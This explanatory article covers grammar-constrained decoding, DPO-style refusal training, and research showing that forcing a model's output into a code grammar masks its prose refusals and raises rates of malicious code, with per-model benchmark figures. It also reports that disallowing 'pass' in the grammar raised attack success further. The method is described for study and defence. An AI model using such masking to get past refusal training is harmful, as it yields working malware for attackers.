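# Constrained decoding, refusal and jailbreaks in code generation

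## Constrained decoding and refusal training

In constrained decoding, software checks each step of a language model's text generation and excludes whatever would break a set of formal rules. The rules may describe a data format such as JSON (a common notation for records with named fields) or a programming language such as Python. Developers mostly use the method when a program, rather than a person, reads the model's reply. Research papers often call it grammar-constrained decoding, and commercial documentation tends to call it "structured outputs".

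Companies that build language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware. The refusal is usually a sentence of ordinary prose, and a Python grammar does not allow a bare English sentence. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) reported in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that models wrote malicious code more often when a standard code grammar constrained them. The constraint then works as a jailbreak, a way to get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

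### The masking procedure

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary $V$. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, the model computes a score for every token in $V$ and turns the scores into probabilities, written $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$. The software samples a token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws a stop token. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

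Nothing in this loop rules any token out. The example in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) is a curly brace, which a model can emit at any moment, including moments when it makes the JSON invalid. Constrained decoding adds some work between computing the probabilities and sampling from them:

1. A parser reads the prefix (the text so far) and works out its position in the grammar.
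2. The decoding engine finds every token that could come next and still leave some way of finishing with an accepted output.
3. The mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The engine divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. The software samples a token from what remains, and the cycle starts again with a longer prefix.

In symbols, let $L(G)$ be the set of outputs that the grammar $G$ accepts, and let $V_G(y_{<t})$ be the set of tokens that some continuation can still complete into a member of $L(G)$. The masked distribution is then

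$$\pi_G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[y_t \in V_G(y_{<t})]}{\sum_{v \in V_G(y_{<t})} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The stop token needs its own rule. Under the definition in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), the mask admits it only if the prefix is already a complete, accepted output.

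A small arithmetic grammar, adapted from one in OpenAI's *Function calling* documentation, makes this concrete. An expression is a number, followed by any quantity of further numbers, each with a plus or minus sign in front:

```
expr:   NUMBER (("+" | "-") NUMBER)*
NUMBER: one or more digits
```

Suppose a user asks for "three plus four" as an expression, and suppose the vocabulary holds only five tokens. With made-up probabilities, the first three steps might look like this (each cell gives the probability before and after masking):

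| Token | Empty prefix | After "3" | After "3+" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.55 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.05 → 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 → 0.75 | 0.02 → 0.025 | 0.10 → 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.03 → 0.0375 | 0.70 → 0.875 |
| + | 0.04 → 0 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.05 → 0 |
| stop | 0.01 → 0 | 0.15 → 0.1875 | 0.10 → 0 |

At the first step, the most probable token is "The", which would begin a sentence. The grammar excludes it, so the probability of "3" rises from 0.30 to 0.75 although the model is unchanged. The allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities, so "3" is three times as probable as "4" both before and after. The grammar allows the stop token after "3", because a single number is an expression, but not after "3+", because an expression can't end with a plus sign. The grammar would also have accepted "3+3", which is the wrong sum.

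*Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes masking from prompting and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Prompting and fine-tuning change how likely each continuation is but leave every continuation possible. Masking removes some continuations, so its guarantee covers only what the decoder can emit, not which continuations the model would otherwise have rated most likely.

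In step 2, the engine checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how much probability the model gives it, as *GrammarRL* (2026) notes. For example, suppose two allowed opening tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the model gives valid endings a total probability of 0.1 after the first and 0.9 after the second. If someone sampled freely and discarded every invalid output, the first token would open about 14% of the remaining outputs (0.06 out of 0.42). Under masking it opens 60% of outputs, and the model then has to finish with an ending to which it gave low probability. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that any masked output that reaches the stop token lies in $L(G)$, but also that the distribution of masked outputs can differ from the model's own distribution over valid outputs.

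The procedure works with any sampling method, but it needs the full set of probabilities at each step, so *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) described it as unusable with services such as OpenAI's. Providers have since started applying the mask on their own servers, using rules the caller supplies. Speed has also become less of an obstacle. Older engines slow down as the vocabulary grows, whereas the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) checks the parser's state once per step. It computes masks up to 700 times faster than its baselines on complex programming-language grammars and brings overall throughput close to that of unconstrained generation.

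### Why developers use it, and the kinds of constraint

Developers usually constrain decoding because small errors in a model's output can break software. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation lists malformed JSON, missing fields and inconsistent data types among the failures that can break an application even after careful prompting. In OpenAI's 2024 figures, training alone brought one GPT-4o model to 93% on the company's own benchmark of complex schemas, and adding the mask brought it to 100%. A 7% failure rate, though tolerable in a chat window, is quite bad in a pipeline that makes thousands of calls a day.

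A model's output has greater consequences in a tool call, because the application executes the function it names with the arguments it supplies. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a "strict" setting that constrains those arguments to the developer's schema. The consequences are also greater for code, because agents and serving systems increasingly compile or run what a model writes before anyone has read it line by line.

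The constraints on offer differ mainly in how much they can express. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware gets the widest choice. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* page, for a widely used open-source server, describes all four of the main kinds, and llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* covers a grammar notation for models that run locally (one of its examples restricts a model to emojis). Among commercial providers, Google's *Structured outputs* documentation for its Gemini models centres on JSON schemas, as Anthropic's does, while OpenAI also accepts grammars from the caller. As of autumn 2026 the picture is roughly this:

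| Kind of constraint | What it allows | Example | Where callers can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice | One item from a list | "positive" or "negative" | vLLM; as a list of permitted field values at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Regular expression | Text that matches a flat pattern | A date followed by a time | vLLM; OpenAI, for custom tools; Anthropic, within a schema |
| JSON schema | JSON with given fields and types | A contact record with name and email | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, vLLM |
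| Context-free grammar | Text built from nested rules, including most programming-language syntax | A simplified database query | vLLM, llama.cpp; OpenAI, for custom tools |

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that, unlike a regular expression, lets each part of a text contain further parts, to any depth. Engines usually implement regular expressions as finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and so can't count arbitrarily many open brackets. OpenAI gives this limit as its reason for converting each JSON schema into a context-free grammar before generation begins. Anthropic also compiles schemas into grammars, but its service rejects schemas that refer to themselves.

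No provider supports the whole JSON Schema standard, and providers differ in which parts they leave out. For example, Google lets a developer set a minimum and maximum for a number, but Anthropic does not.

A constraint can also apply to only part of the model's output. XGrammar is one of the engines behind vLLM, and its *Structural Tag Usage* guide describes formats that leave the text free until a trigger appears and constrain only what follows. Anthropic applies its grammar to the final answer but not to the reasoning before it. In Anthropic's system, a refusal also takes precedence over the schema.

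### What valid output does and does not guarantee

Output is valid if the grammar accepts it. Constrained decoding guarantees validity only for finished outputs, so if generation hits a length limit, the caller may receive an incomplete record. A valid program can still fail in several separate ways.

Code that parses may still use names or types wrongly. For example, a line of Python that adds a number to a piece of text parses but crashes when it runs. *Decode-Time Grammars* documents a related failure. When Qwen3-0.6B, a deliberately small model, wrote database queries with the column name left unconstrained, all 90 queries in one test set were well formed, but every one named a column that did not exist. A fixed grammar can require an identifier at a given position, but it can't specify which identifiers the programmer has declared, because that depends on the rest of the program or on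 the database. The paper's method builds parts of the grammar during generation, from the names available at that point. On its database tasks, this raised the share of queries with matching execution results from 76% to 100%. A tighter grammar can therefore handle some checks that would otherwise come later. Zhang, Xu and their co-authors still claim only a "slice of correctness" for their method, which leaves choices such as the algorithm to the model.

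Functional correctness, meaning that the program does what the user asked, is harder still to guarantee. OpenAI gives the example of valid JSON that contains a wrong step in a mathematical solution. Google advises developers to validate values and to handle output that fits the schema but is semantically incorrect. OpenAI also warns that a complicated grammar may itself lead a model to produce long, repetitive text that is valid but wrong.

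Safety is separate from syntactic validity, type correctness and functional correctness. A script that lists the files in a folder and a script that deletes them can both follow the same grammar, pass a type check and do what their author intended, so a harmful program can pass all of these tests. A standard Python grammar accepts all Python programs, including harmful ones. Preventing a model from producing them therefore depends on its training or a separate check.

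### How developers train refusal

The mask acts on probabilities after the model has computed them. Refusal training changes the model that computes them. The simplest version uses examples: developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and adjust the model's parameters so that the refusal becomes more probable after that request. Zhang, Lu and Li state the usual aim of safety training, by whatever method, as a condition on the model's whole output distribution. For a harmful prompt $x$, with $R$ the set of refusals,

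$$\Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\,y \in R\,] \approx 1$$

and the members of $R$ are natural-language responses such as "I am sorry".

Preference training also shows the model what to avoid, which example responses alone don't do. Each training item has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. In standard safety training, the better response refuses a harmful request and the worse one carries it out. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses to match these preferences. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

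Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, is now one of the most widely used. Its derivation is short, and it explains a property of DPO that matters for masked generation. Suppose a reward $r(x,y)$ existed. The best model under the drift penalty would then be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

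where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to $x$, which is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance that a person prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and what remains is an objective that developers can minimise directly:

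$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x, y)$ is shorthand for $\log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the response $y$ more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable.

The other symbols are as follows.

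- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the same model before preference training. Comparing against it takes the place of an explicit drift penalty, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.
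- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Each training step pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and pushes harder when the model ranks $y_l$ above $y_w$. Rafailov et al. found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

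The loss for a given pair contains the probabilities of only the two responses in it, so a drop in the loss does not show whether other harmful responses have become less likely. Suppose that before training, a model gives a refusal probability 0.60, harmful program A 0.20, harmful program B 0.10 and everything else 0.10. (Real models spread probability over vastly more responses.) In the training pair, the refusal is the preferred response and program A the rejected one. Suppose training then raises the refusal to 0.80 and lowers program A to 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on the pair drops from 0.693 to 0.613 whether program B falls to 0.02 or rises to 0.12.

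In practice, lowering the probability of program A probably also lowers that of similar programs, because all responses share the same parameters. A large data set also contains many different harmful responses. Probabilities must sum to one, so as a refusal's probability approaches one, little remains for other responses. But the objective sets no target for how the model divides that remainder, so the division depends on generalisation. If every pair in the data set ranks a refusal above a harmful completion, no pair compares two responses that both comply in form, such as a harmful program and a harmless one.

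## Why masking refusals can leave harmful code

While a model is free to refuse, it matters little that its preference data never compared a harmful program with a harmless one, because the refusal takes nearly all of the probability. A mask that removes the refusal leaves only programs to choose from, and then the missing comparison matters a great deal. The argument that callers will mostly get harmful code in this situation has four premises:

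1. The grammar excludes the refusals that the model learned.
2. The decoder has to return something that the grammar accepts.
3. Refusal training did not make harmless code more likely than harmful code.
4. Most of the probability that remains belongs to code that does what the user asked.

Zhang, Lu and Li write the first premise as $R \cap L(G) = \varnothing$, meaning that no refusal is a valid output, so a masked model refuses with probability zero. They state the other premises less formally, saying that the mask forces the model to continue in code, where nobody has explicitly taught it to behave safely. Each premise can fail while the others hold, and none is true of every system.

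### An example with three kinds of response

Suppose a model can respond to a request for malware with a refusal in prose, harmful code, or harmless code (valid code that does not carry out the request). The probabilities below are made up. Refusal training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.70 to 0.97 and divides the probability of each kind of code by ten.

| Response | Before training | After training | Before training, refusal masked | After training, refusal masked |
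|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful code | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmless code | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In a chat window the training looks like a success, since harmful code falls from 27% of responses to 2.7%. Under the mask it makes no difference at all. If $h$ is the probability of harmful code and $s$ that of harmless code, the harmful share after masking is

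$$\frac{h}{h+s} = \frac{1}{1 + s/h}$$

The probability of a refusal does not appear in this formula. If training raised the refusal rate from 97% to 99.99% and reduced the probabilities of both kinds of code by the same factor, the masked model would still write harmful code 90% of the time.

So training helps under the mask only if it lowers the ratio of harmful to harmless code. Cutting the harmful share from 90% to 10% would mean moving the odds from 9:1 to 1:9, an 81-fold change. The refusal rate in chat doesn't show whether this has happened. Suppose the model refuses 97% of the time in chat after training. If the remaining probability is 0.010 for harmful code and 0.020 for harmless code, the harmful share under the mask is about 33%. If it is 0.0285 and 0.0015, the share is 95%, which is worse than before training.

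### Refusals that the grammar allows

A Python grammar rejects a bare sentence such as "I cannot assist with that", but it normally accepts the same words in a comment. It also accepts a program that only prints an apology. Even the word "Sorry" parses as Python, because the parser treats it as a variable name, and the program crashes only when run. The equation above therefore holds for ordinary prose refusals but not for all refusals.

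JSON schemas also vary in whether they leave room for a refusal. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, one user reported that a model put "I'm sorry" in a text field when the schema included one. When the schema allowed only an integer, there was no place for an apology, and the example output in the thread contains a zero. OpenAI's separate refusal field stayed empty. One user's test is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a caller could easily have mistaken that zero for a real answer.

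Even if the grammar allows some refusals, masking will leave mostly code when those refusals are much less probable than the code. Suppose the trained model's 0.97 probability of refusing includes only 0.001 for refusals written as comments. After masking, these comments would make up about 3% of outputs and harmful code about 87%. For refusals to reach half of the masked outputs, the comments would need a probability of 0.03, equal to that of all the code. Training on plain-sentence refusals probably does little to raise their probability that far. Refusing in a single fixed form is also fragile, because it works only while the caller's grammar allows that form.

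Some services add to the prompt as well as applying a mask. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a developer turns on structured outputs, the service adds a system prompt that explains the expected format. This added text affects the model's probabilities. It could make a refusal inside the format more likely, or it could make a compliant answer more likely. The example above doesn't cover either effect.

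A mask can also remove trained behaviour unrelated to safety. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe an agent in commercial use that stopped calling its tools when its developers required the final answer to fit a JSON schema. Without the schema, but with the same parameters, prompts and tool definitions, the model called the tools and finished its tasks. The researchers traced the problem to the serving software, which had compiled the schema into masks that blocked the tokens that open a tool call. The replies still fit the schema, so the caller could not tell from their format that a step was missing.

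Li and his co-authors also hypothesize that models may come to put the schema ahead of choosing an action, but the masking explanation is better supported. It also applies to refusals, although a mask that blocks every tool call may still allow a few refusals, because a tool call has to begin with particular marker tokens while a refusal can be phrased in many ways.

### Stopping instead of answering

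Formal work on constrained decoding often assumes that the decoder can always continue. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), for example, assumes that after every reachable prefix, at least one allowed token has a probability above zero. This assumption is reasonable in proofs about a decoder, but a real system can have options other than continuing.

The simplest way for a constrained model to refuse a harmful request is to write nothing. An empty file is a valid Python program, so a grammar that follows Python's own rules allows the stop token at the first step. But models learn to refuse in words, so they are likely to give an immediate stop very little probability, and a caller might mistake the empty output for a fault.

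Providers also let their models refuse when a developer has asked for a schema. OpenAI's documentation lists a refusal as one reason a response might not match the schema. Anthropic's service marks a refusal with its own stop reason, returns the normal success code, and bills the developer for the tokens. By design, a developer can ask either service for JSON and receive something else, so the second premise is false for both.

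An exit helps only if something triggers it. If the mask removes the opening of a refusal before any other part of the system detects it, the software receives only what looks like an ordinary unfinished program. Using OpenAI's own service, Zhang, Lu and Li got harmful code from GPT-5 more often with a code grammar than without one. OpenAI's promise about refusals concerns JSON schemas, and it evidently did not protect every request that used a code grammar. When people run a model on their own hardware, they decide whether it has an exit at all.

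### Where the preference for harmful code comes from

The example started with harmful code nine times as probable as harmless code. The exact ratio is invented, but there are good reasons to expect a high one. Before a model learns to refuse, it learns from a huge body of text and code, and then from examples of people asking for things and getting them. After that training, a program that does what the user asked for is a far more likely response than an unrelated program, even when the request is for malware.

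This reasoning depends on the model's ability. A weak model may try to write the malware and produce something that doesn't work, so Zhang, Lu and Li measured separately whether a judge found an output harmful and whether the code did what the request asked. On average, fewer outputs did what was asked than were judged harmful. Among stronger models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were exceptions. Under a grammar, they often responded to malicious requests with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. Harmless code clearly had a substantial share of the probability for these two models, although the grammar still raised their rate of harmful output.

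In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails. Their account of jailbreaks helps to explain why refusal training might leave the ratio unchanged.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In one group of tests, Wei and his co-authors gave models harmless-looking rules about wording that excluded the usual refusals. The models complied with requests for advice about crime, among other things. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage refusal wording, no prompt in the data set produced the forbidden behaviour. The effect therefore depended on the content of the rules, not just on the presence of extra text.

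A model that reads a rule about wording can still break the rule and refuse, so more safety training might lead it to do so. A mask also restricts wording, but it sets the probability of the refusal to zero, however strongly the training favours it. Wei and his co-authors assumed an attacker who could change only the prompt, through a chat interface, so their tests did not cover control over the decoder.

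Their explanation of what happens next does carry over. Once a response has started, they argue, what the model learned in pretraining strongly favours continuing over an abrupt reversal. A code grammar makes the response start as code. After ten lines of a program, the eleventh line is a much more natural continuation than an apology in a comment, even if the grammar would allow the comment. (Refusal training also seems to act mostly on the first few tokens of a response, which makes the forced start more damaging.)

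The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities in areas where nobody trained it to refuse. Wei and his co-authors include requests for unusual output formats, such as JSON, among these areas. This is close to the third premise, that refusal training teaches the model to decline in English but leaves its preferences among programs roughly unchanged.

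The two failures can combine when a grammar constrains the output. The mask blocks the refusal, so the model answers in code. If its safety training has not generalised to code, which is the failure called mismatched generalisation, that training no longer steers the answer. A model that has learned to behave safely in code could lose its prose refusals and still do no harm.

### How far refusal training carries over

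Tool calls are useful for studying mismatched generalisation because researchers can test them without a mask. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request had three matched versions: a plain chat message, one with tools available, and one with tools and more pressure in the wording. They used twenty fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it asked for protected data or lacked a required approval.

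When given tools, models sometimes make unsafe calls for requests they refused in chat. With ordinary wording, the share of each model's refused requests that led to an unsafe call in the matched version with tools ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. All the models could still have refused in prose, which suggests that the mask is not the only problem.

Gupta and his co-authors report another figure that bears more directly on the ratio of harmful to harmless code. When a model made a tool call in response to a harmful request, between 73% and 100% of the calls were unsafe, depending on the model. Command R 7B made few unsafe calls overall because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Much as in the example, refusals hide what the model does when it acts.

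The comparison has limits. These models chose when to call a tool, so they probably made calls on the requests they were least inclined to refuse, whereas a mask forces an answer to every request. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so having tools wasn't the only difference from the chat versions. And all five models are open-weight and from earlier generations, none close to the current frontier. A system prompt with explicit safety reminders also narrowed the gap, from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

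Training on text refusals can change tool calls too. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which the training data contained no tool calls. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the refusals carried over to the decision to call a retrieval tool, and the models kept the benign behaviour that the researchers tested. In other runs, Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped making calls on benign requests. The pilot used only one random seed per run, so it shows that transfer is possible but is weak evidence of how common it is.

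Refusal training could plausibly also transfer in part to code, because training against the harmful programs in the preference data may lower the probability of similar harmful programs more than that of harmless ones, which would improve the ratio. Zhang, Lu and Li found that refusal-only training reduced harmful output under a grammar in all three models they trained, only slightly in one and by almost half in another. The example, in which training leaves the ratio unchanged, is therefore too pessimistic for at least some models.

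Some developers have also moved away from training that rewards only refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, compares refusal training with a method that targets the safety of the output. Its controlled experiment uses two models that differ only in their safety training. The paper also compares o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with the newer method.

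Training of this kind could reward a harmless answer over a harmful one even when neither is a refusal. This might explain why GPT-5 often answers with `pass`, but that is still a guess, because GPT-5 also differs from other models in architecture, data and general ability.

### Masking compared with exact conditioning

The three-class example removes all refusals at once and scales up whatever remains. A real mask works token by token, which can give a different result, as in the earlier example with two opening tokens.

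Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define the distribution that someone would ideally sample from. It keeps the model's own probabilities for whole valid outputs and rescales them:

$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x) \cdot \mathbf{1}[y \in L(G)]}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x) \cdot \mathbf{1}[y' \in L(G)]}$$

This is exact conditioning. To sample from $Q$ one token at a time, the decoder has to weight each candidate token by its future:

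$$Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot c(y_{\le t})$$

Here $c(y_{\le t})$ is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued from this point without masking. Park et al. call this expected future grammaticality. Masking replaces the probability with 1 if any valid ending exists, however improbable, and with 0 if none does.

The gap can be much wider than in the earlier example. Suppose the model gives opening A a probability of 0.9 and opening B 0.1, but only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, compared with all of those after B.

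| Opening | Model's probability | Share of continuations that are valid | Share of outputs under masking | Share of outputs under exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 90% | 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8% |
| B | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 0.100 / 0.109 ≈ 92% |

Park and his co-authors show the same effect with a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a grammar, it did so about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The first digit was about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the decoder could only produce 00000, even though the model gave that string a very low probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through this kind of grammar for a model that gives all 17 valid strings equal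 probability. Masking produces 00000 half of the time instead of the correct 1/17.

Something similar could happen to a refusal. A model that is about to refuse may well start with the token "I". Python allows a variable named I, so a Python grammar may allow this token and then block the words that would normally follow it. The model then has to continue from "I" as if it were the start of a program. If "I" corresponds to opening A, most masked outputs begin this way, although without the mask the model would almost never write a program that starts with "I".

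The effect of this distortion on safety depends on the programs that follow each opening. If every valid program after A is harmless and 90% of those after B are harmful, masking gives 9% harmful code and exact conditioning gives about 83%. If instead 90% of the valid programs after A are harmful and all of those after B are harmless, masking gives 81% and exact conditioning about 7%. Masking can therefore produce more or less harmful code than exact conditioning, and there seems to be no general reason to expect either.

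It might seem that exact conditioning would bring refusals back, since it respects the model's own preferences more closely. But $Q$ also gives probability zero to everything outside the grammar, including every prose refusal. Among valid outputs, it preserves the model's ratios, a property that *AdapTrack* (2025) states as its goal. For any two valid outputs $y$ and $y'$,

$$\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)}$$

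If harmful code was nine times as probable as harmless code before conditioning, it still is afterwards. Exact conditioning produces the 90% in the three-class example. It would also give refusals in comments their correct share, but that share was 3% in the earlier calculation. Exact conditioning corrects how the decoder samples programs, but the refusal is missing because of what the grammar permits.

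Exact conditioning is also hard to carry out. To calculate $c$, the decoder would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Each probability depends on every token before it, so the grammar's rules can't be used to shorten the calculation. Park and his co-authors propose a method that starts with ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability went to continuations outside the grammar, then uses that record to correct later samples. The results approach exact conditioning over many samples, but the first sample is no better than a masked one. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) distinguishes these methods by how far they go back after an error. Masking goes back to just before the bad token, Park's method returns to the beginning, and the paper's own method picks a point at random, favoring recent tokens where the model was uncertain.

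The simplest exact method is to sample freely and discard invalid outputs, which *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls rejection sampling. With the numbers in the three-class example, this takes about 3 attempts on average before refusal training and about 33 afterwards. The roughly 32 discarded drafts are all refusals. If the software stopped after five attempts, all five would be refusals 86% of the time, and it could return one of them to the caller. Developers avoid this method because it is slow and can't guarantee a valid output within a fixed number of attempts, but it does keep the evidence that the model was refusing.

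## What tests of constrained models found

The three-class example assumed that 90% of a masked model's outputs would be harmful. To measure the real rate, Zhang, Lu and Li sent the same malicious requests to ten models, both with free decoding and with a standard code grammar. With the grammar, 53% to 92% of requests led to harmful output, depending on the model (averaged over two sets of requests). Every model's rate was higher than with free decoding. On a stricter measure, the rates were lower, and one model's rate was slightly lower with the grammar than with free decoding.

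### Requests and measures

The requests came from RMCBench, a benchmark that covers ten types of malicious coding scenario, and MalwareBench, which covers six types related to malware. Both contain plain requests and versions with jailbreak wording added. Zhang and his co-authors used only the plain ones, 182 from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench, to separate the effect of the grammar from that of jailbreak wording. They ran every test three times and averaged the results.

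The researchers ran LLaMA3-8B and four Qwen2.5 models locally. They used the other five models through APIs, which pass requests to a provider's servers. OpenAI served GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Fireworks AI, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models, served GPT-OSS-120B and two MiniMax models.

Attack success rate is the share of malicious requests that yield output judged harmful, including code that carries out only part of the request. Malicious rate is stricter and includes only requests for which the code performs the malicious function the user asked for. For example, a program that contains pieces of a credential stealer but could not steal anything would count toward the attack success rate but not the malicious rate.

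A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made both judgments by reading the responses. The malicious rate therefore measures how often code looks as if it would work, which is weaker evidence than running it.

### Results for the ten models

On the five local models, the average attack success rate rose from 54.92% to 81.82% and the malicious rate from 36.61% to 54.58%. On the five API models, the attack success rate rose from 22.00% to 67.39% and the malicious rate from 11.04% to 36.62%. The table gives each model's average over the two benchmarks as rounded percentages.

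| Model | Attack success, free | Attack success, grammar | Malicious rate, free | Malicious rate, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28 | 83 | 22 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61 | 92 | 43 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 84 | 44 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59 | 83 | 40 | 61 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54 | 67 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 53 | 15 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25 | 53 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13 | 65 | 7 | 27 |
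| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20 | 82 | 8 | 45 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20 | 83 | 10 | 50 |

The rate of harmful output rose more for the API models mainly because it started lower. Without the grammar, about 45% of requests to the local models and 78% of those to the API models produced no harmful output. The rise under the grammar equals about 60% of that share for the local models and 58% for the API models. The similarity between the two groups is probably a coincidence, since the same calculation gives anything from 27% (LLaMA3-8B) to 80% (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) for individual models. But the results suggest that a low rate of harmful output in ordinary use is a poor guide to what a model will do under a grammar. The two MiniMax models, for example, looked safer than GPT-5 without the grammar but much less safe with it.

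GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini resisted attacks best under the grammar, partly because they so often answered with `pass`. When the researchers changed the grammar to disallow `pass`, attack success on RMCBench rose from 55.49% to 70.30% for GPT-5 and from 53.48% to 63.75% for GPT-5-mini.

The malicious rate matters most on MalwareBench, where it is far lower than the attack success rate. Without the grammar, the judge labelled about 32% of GPT-5's responses as harmful but found that only 4% did what the user had asked. Attack success rates therefore include many responses of limited use to an attacker. The grammar also raised the malicious rate on MalwareBench, from an average of 2.6% to 26.1% across the five API models.

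Zhang and his co-authors also ran six other jailbreak methods on the same models. The most successful on average, which was designed for code, had an attack success rate of 71.25% on the local models and 39.95% on the API models. Several general-purpose jailbreaks produced less harmful code than the plain requests did. The researchers suggest that these methods degrade the quality of a model's work, and malicious code takes a fair amount of skill. Another method, which builds a special grammar for each request, averaged about 30% and 28%, lower than the rates for an ordinary grammar of the kind a developer might use for legitimate work.

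Like the Python grammar, grammars for C++ and Java each raised attack success when the researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### The exception: LLaMA3-8B on MalwareBench

With the grammar, LLaMA3-8B's attack success on MalwareBench rose from 48.65% to 70.10%, while its malicious rate fell from 33.96% to 26.98%. Dividing the malicious rate by attack success gives the share of outputs judged harmful that did what the user asked, which fell from about 70% to about 38%.

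Part of the explanation is that the grammar makes a model attempt requests it would have refused, and a small model is likely to fail at many of them. But those failures can't lower the malicious rate, because refused requests added nothing to it. The rate can fall only if the model also stopped producing working code for some requests it had previously carried out. The net loss is about 22 of the 320 requests.

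The grammar may simply have made the model's code worse. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) shows how this can happen when a constraint is incomplete, meaning it rejects some valid code in the target language. In one TypeScript example, the constraint blocked a call to a function that the model had not yet defined, so the model had to choose an existing function instead. More generally, incomplete constraints pushed the model towards solutions it would rarely have written otherwise, and fewer of its programs worked. Zhang and his co-authors did not test whether their Python grammar rejected valid code. The drop of 22 requests could also be partly noise.

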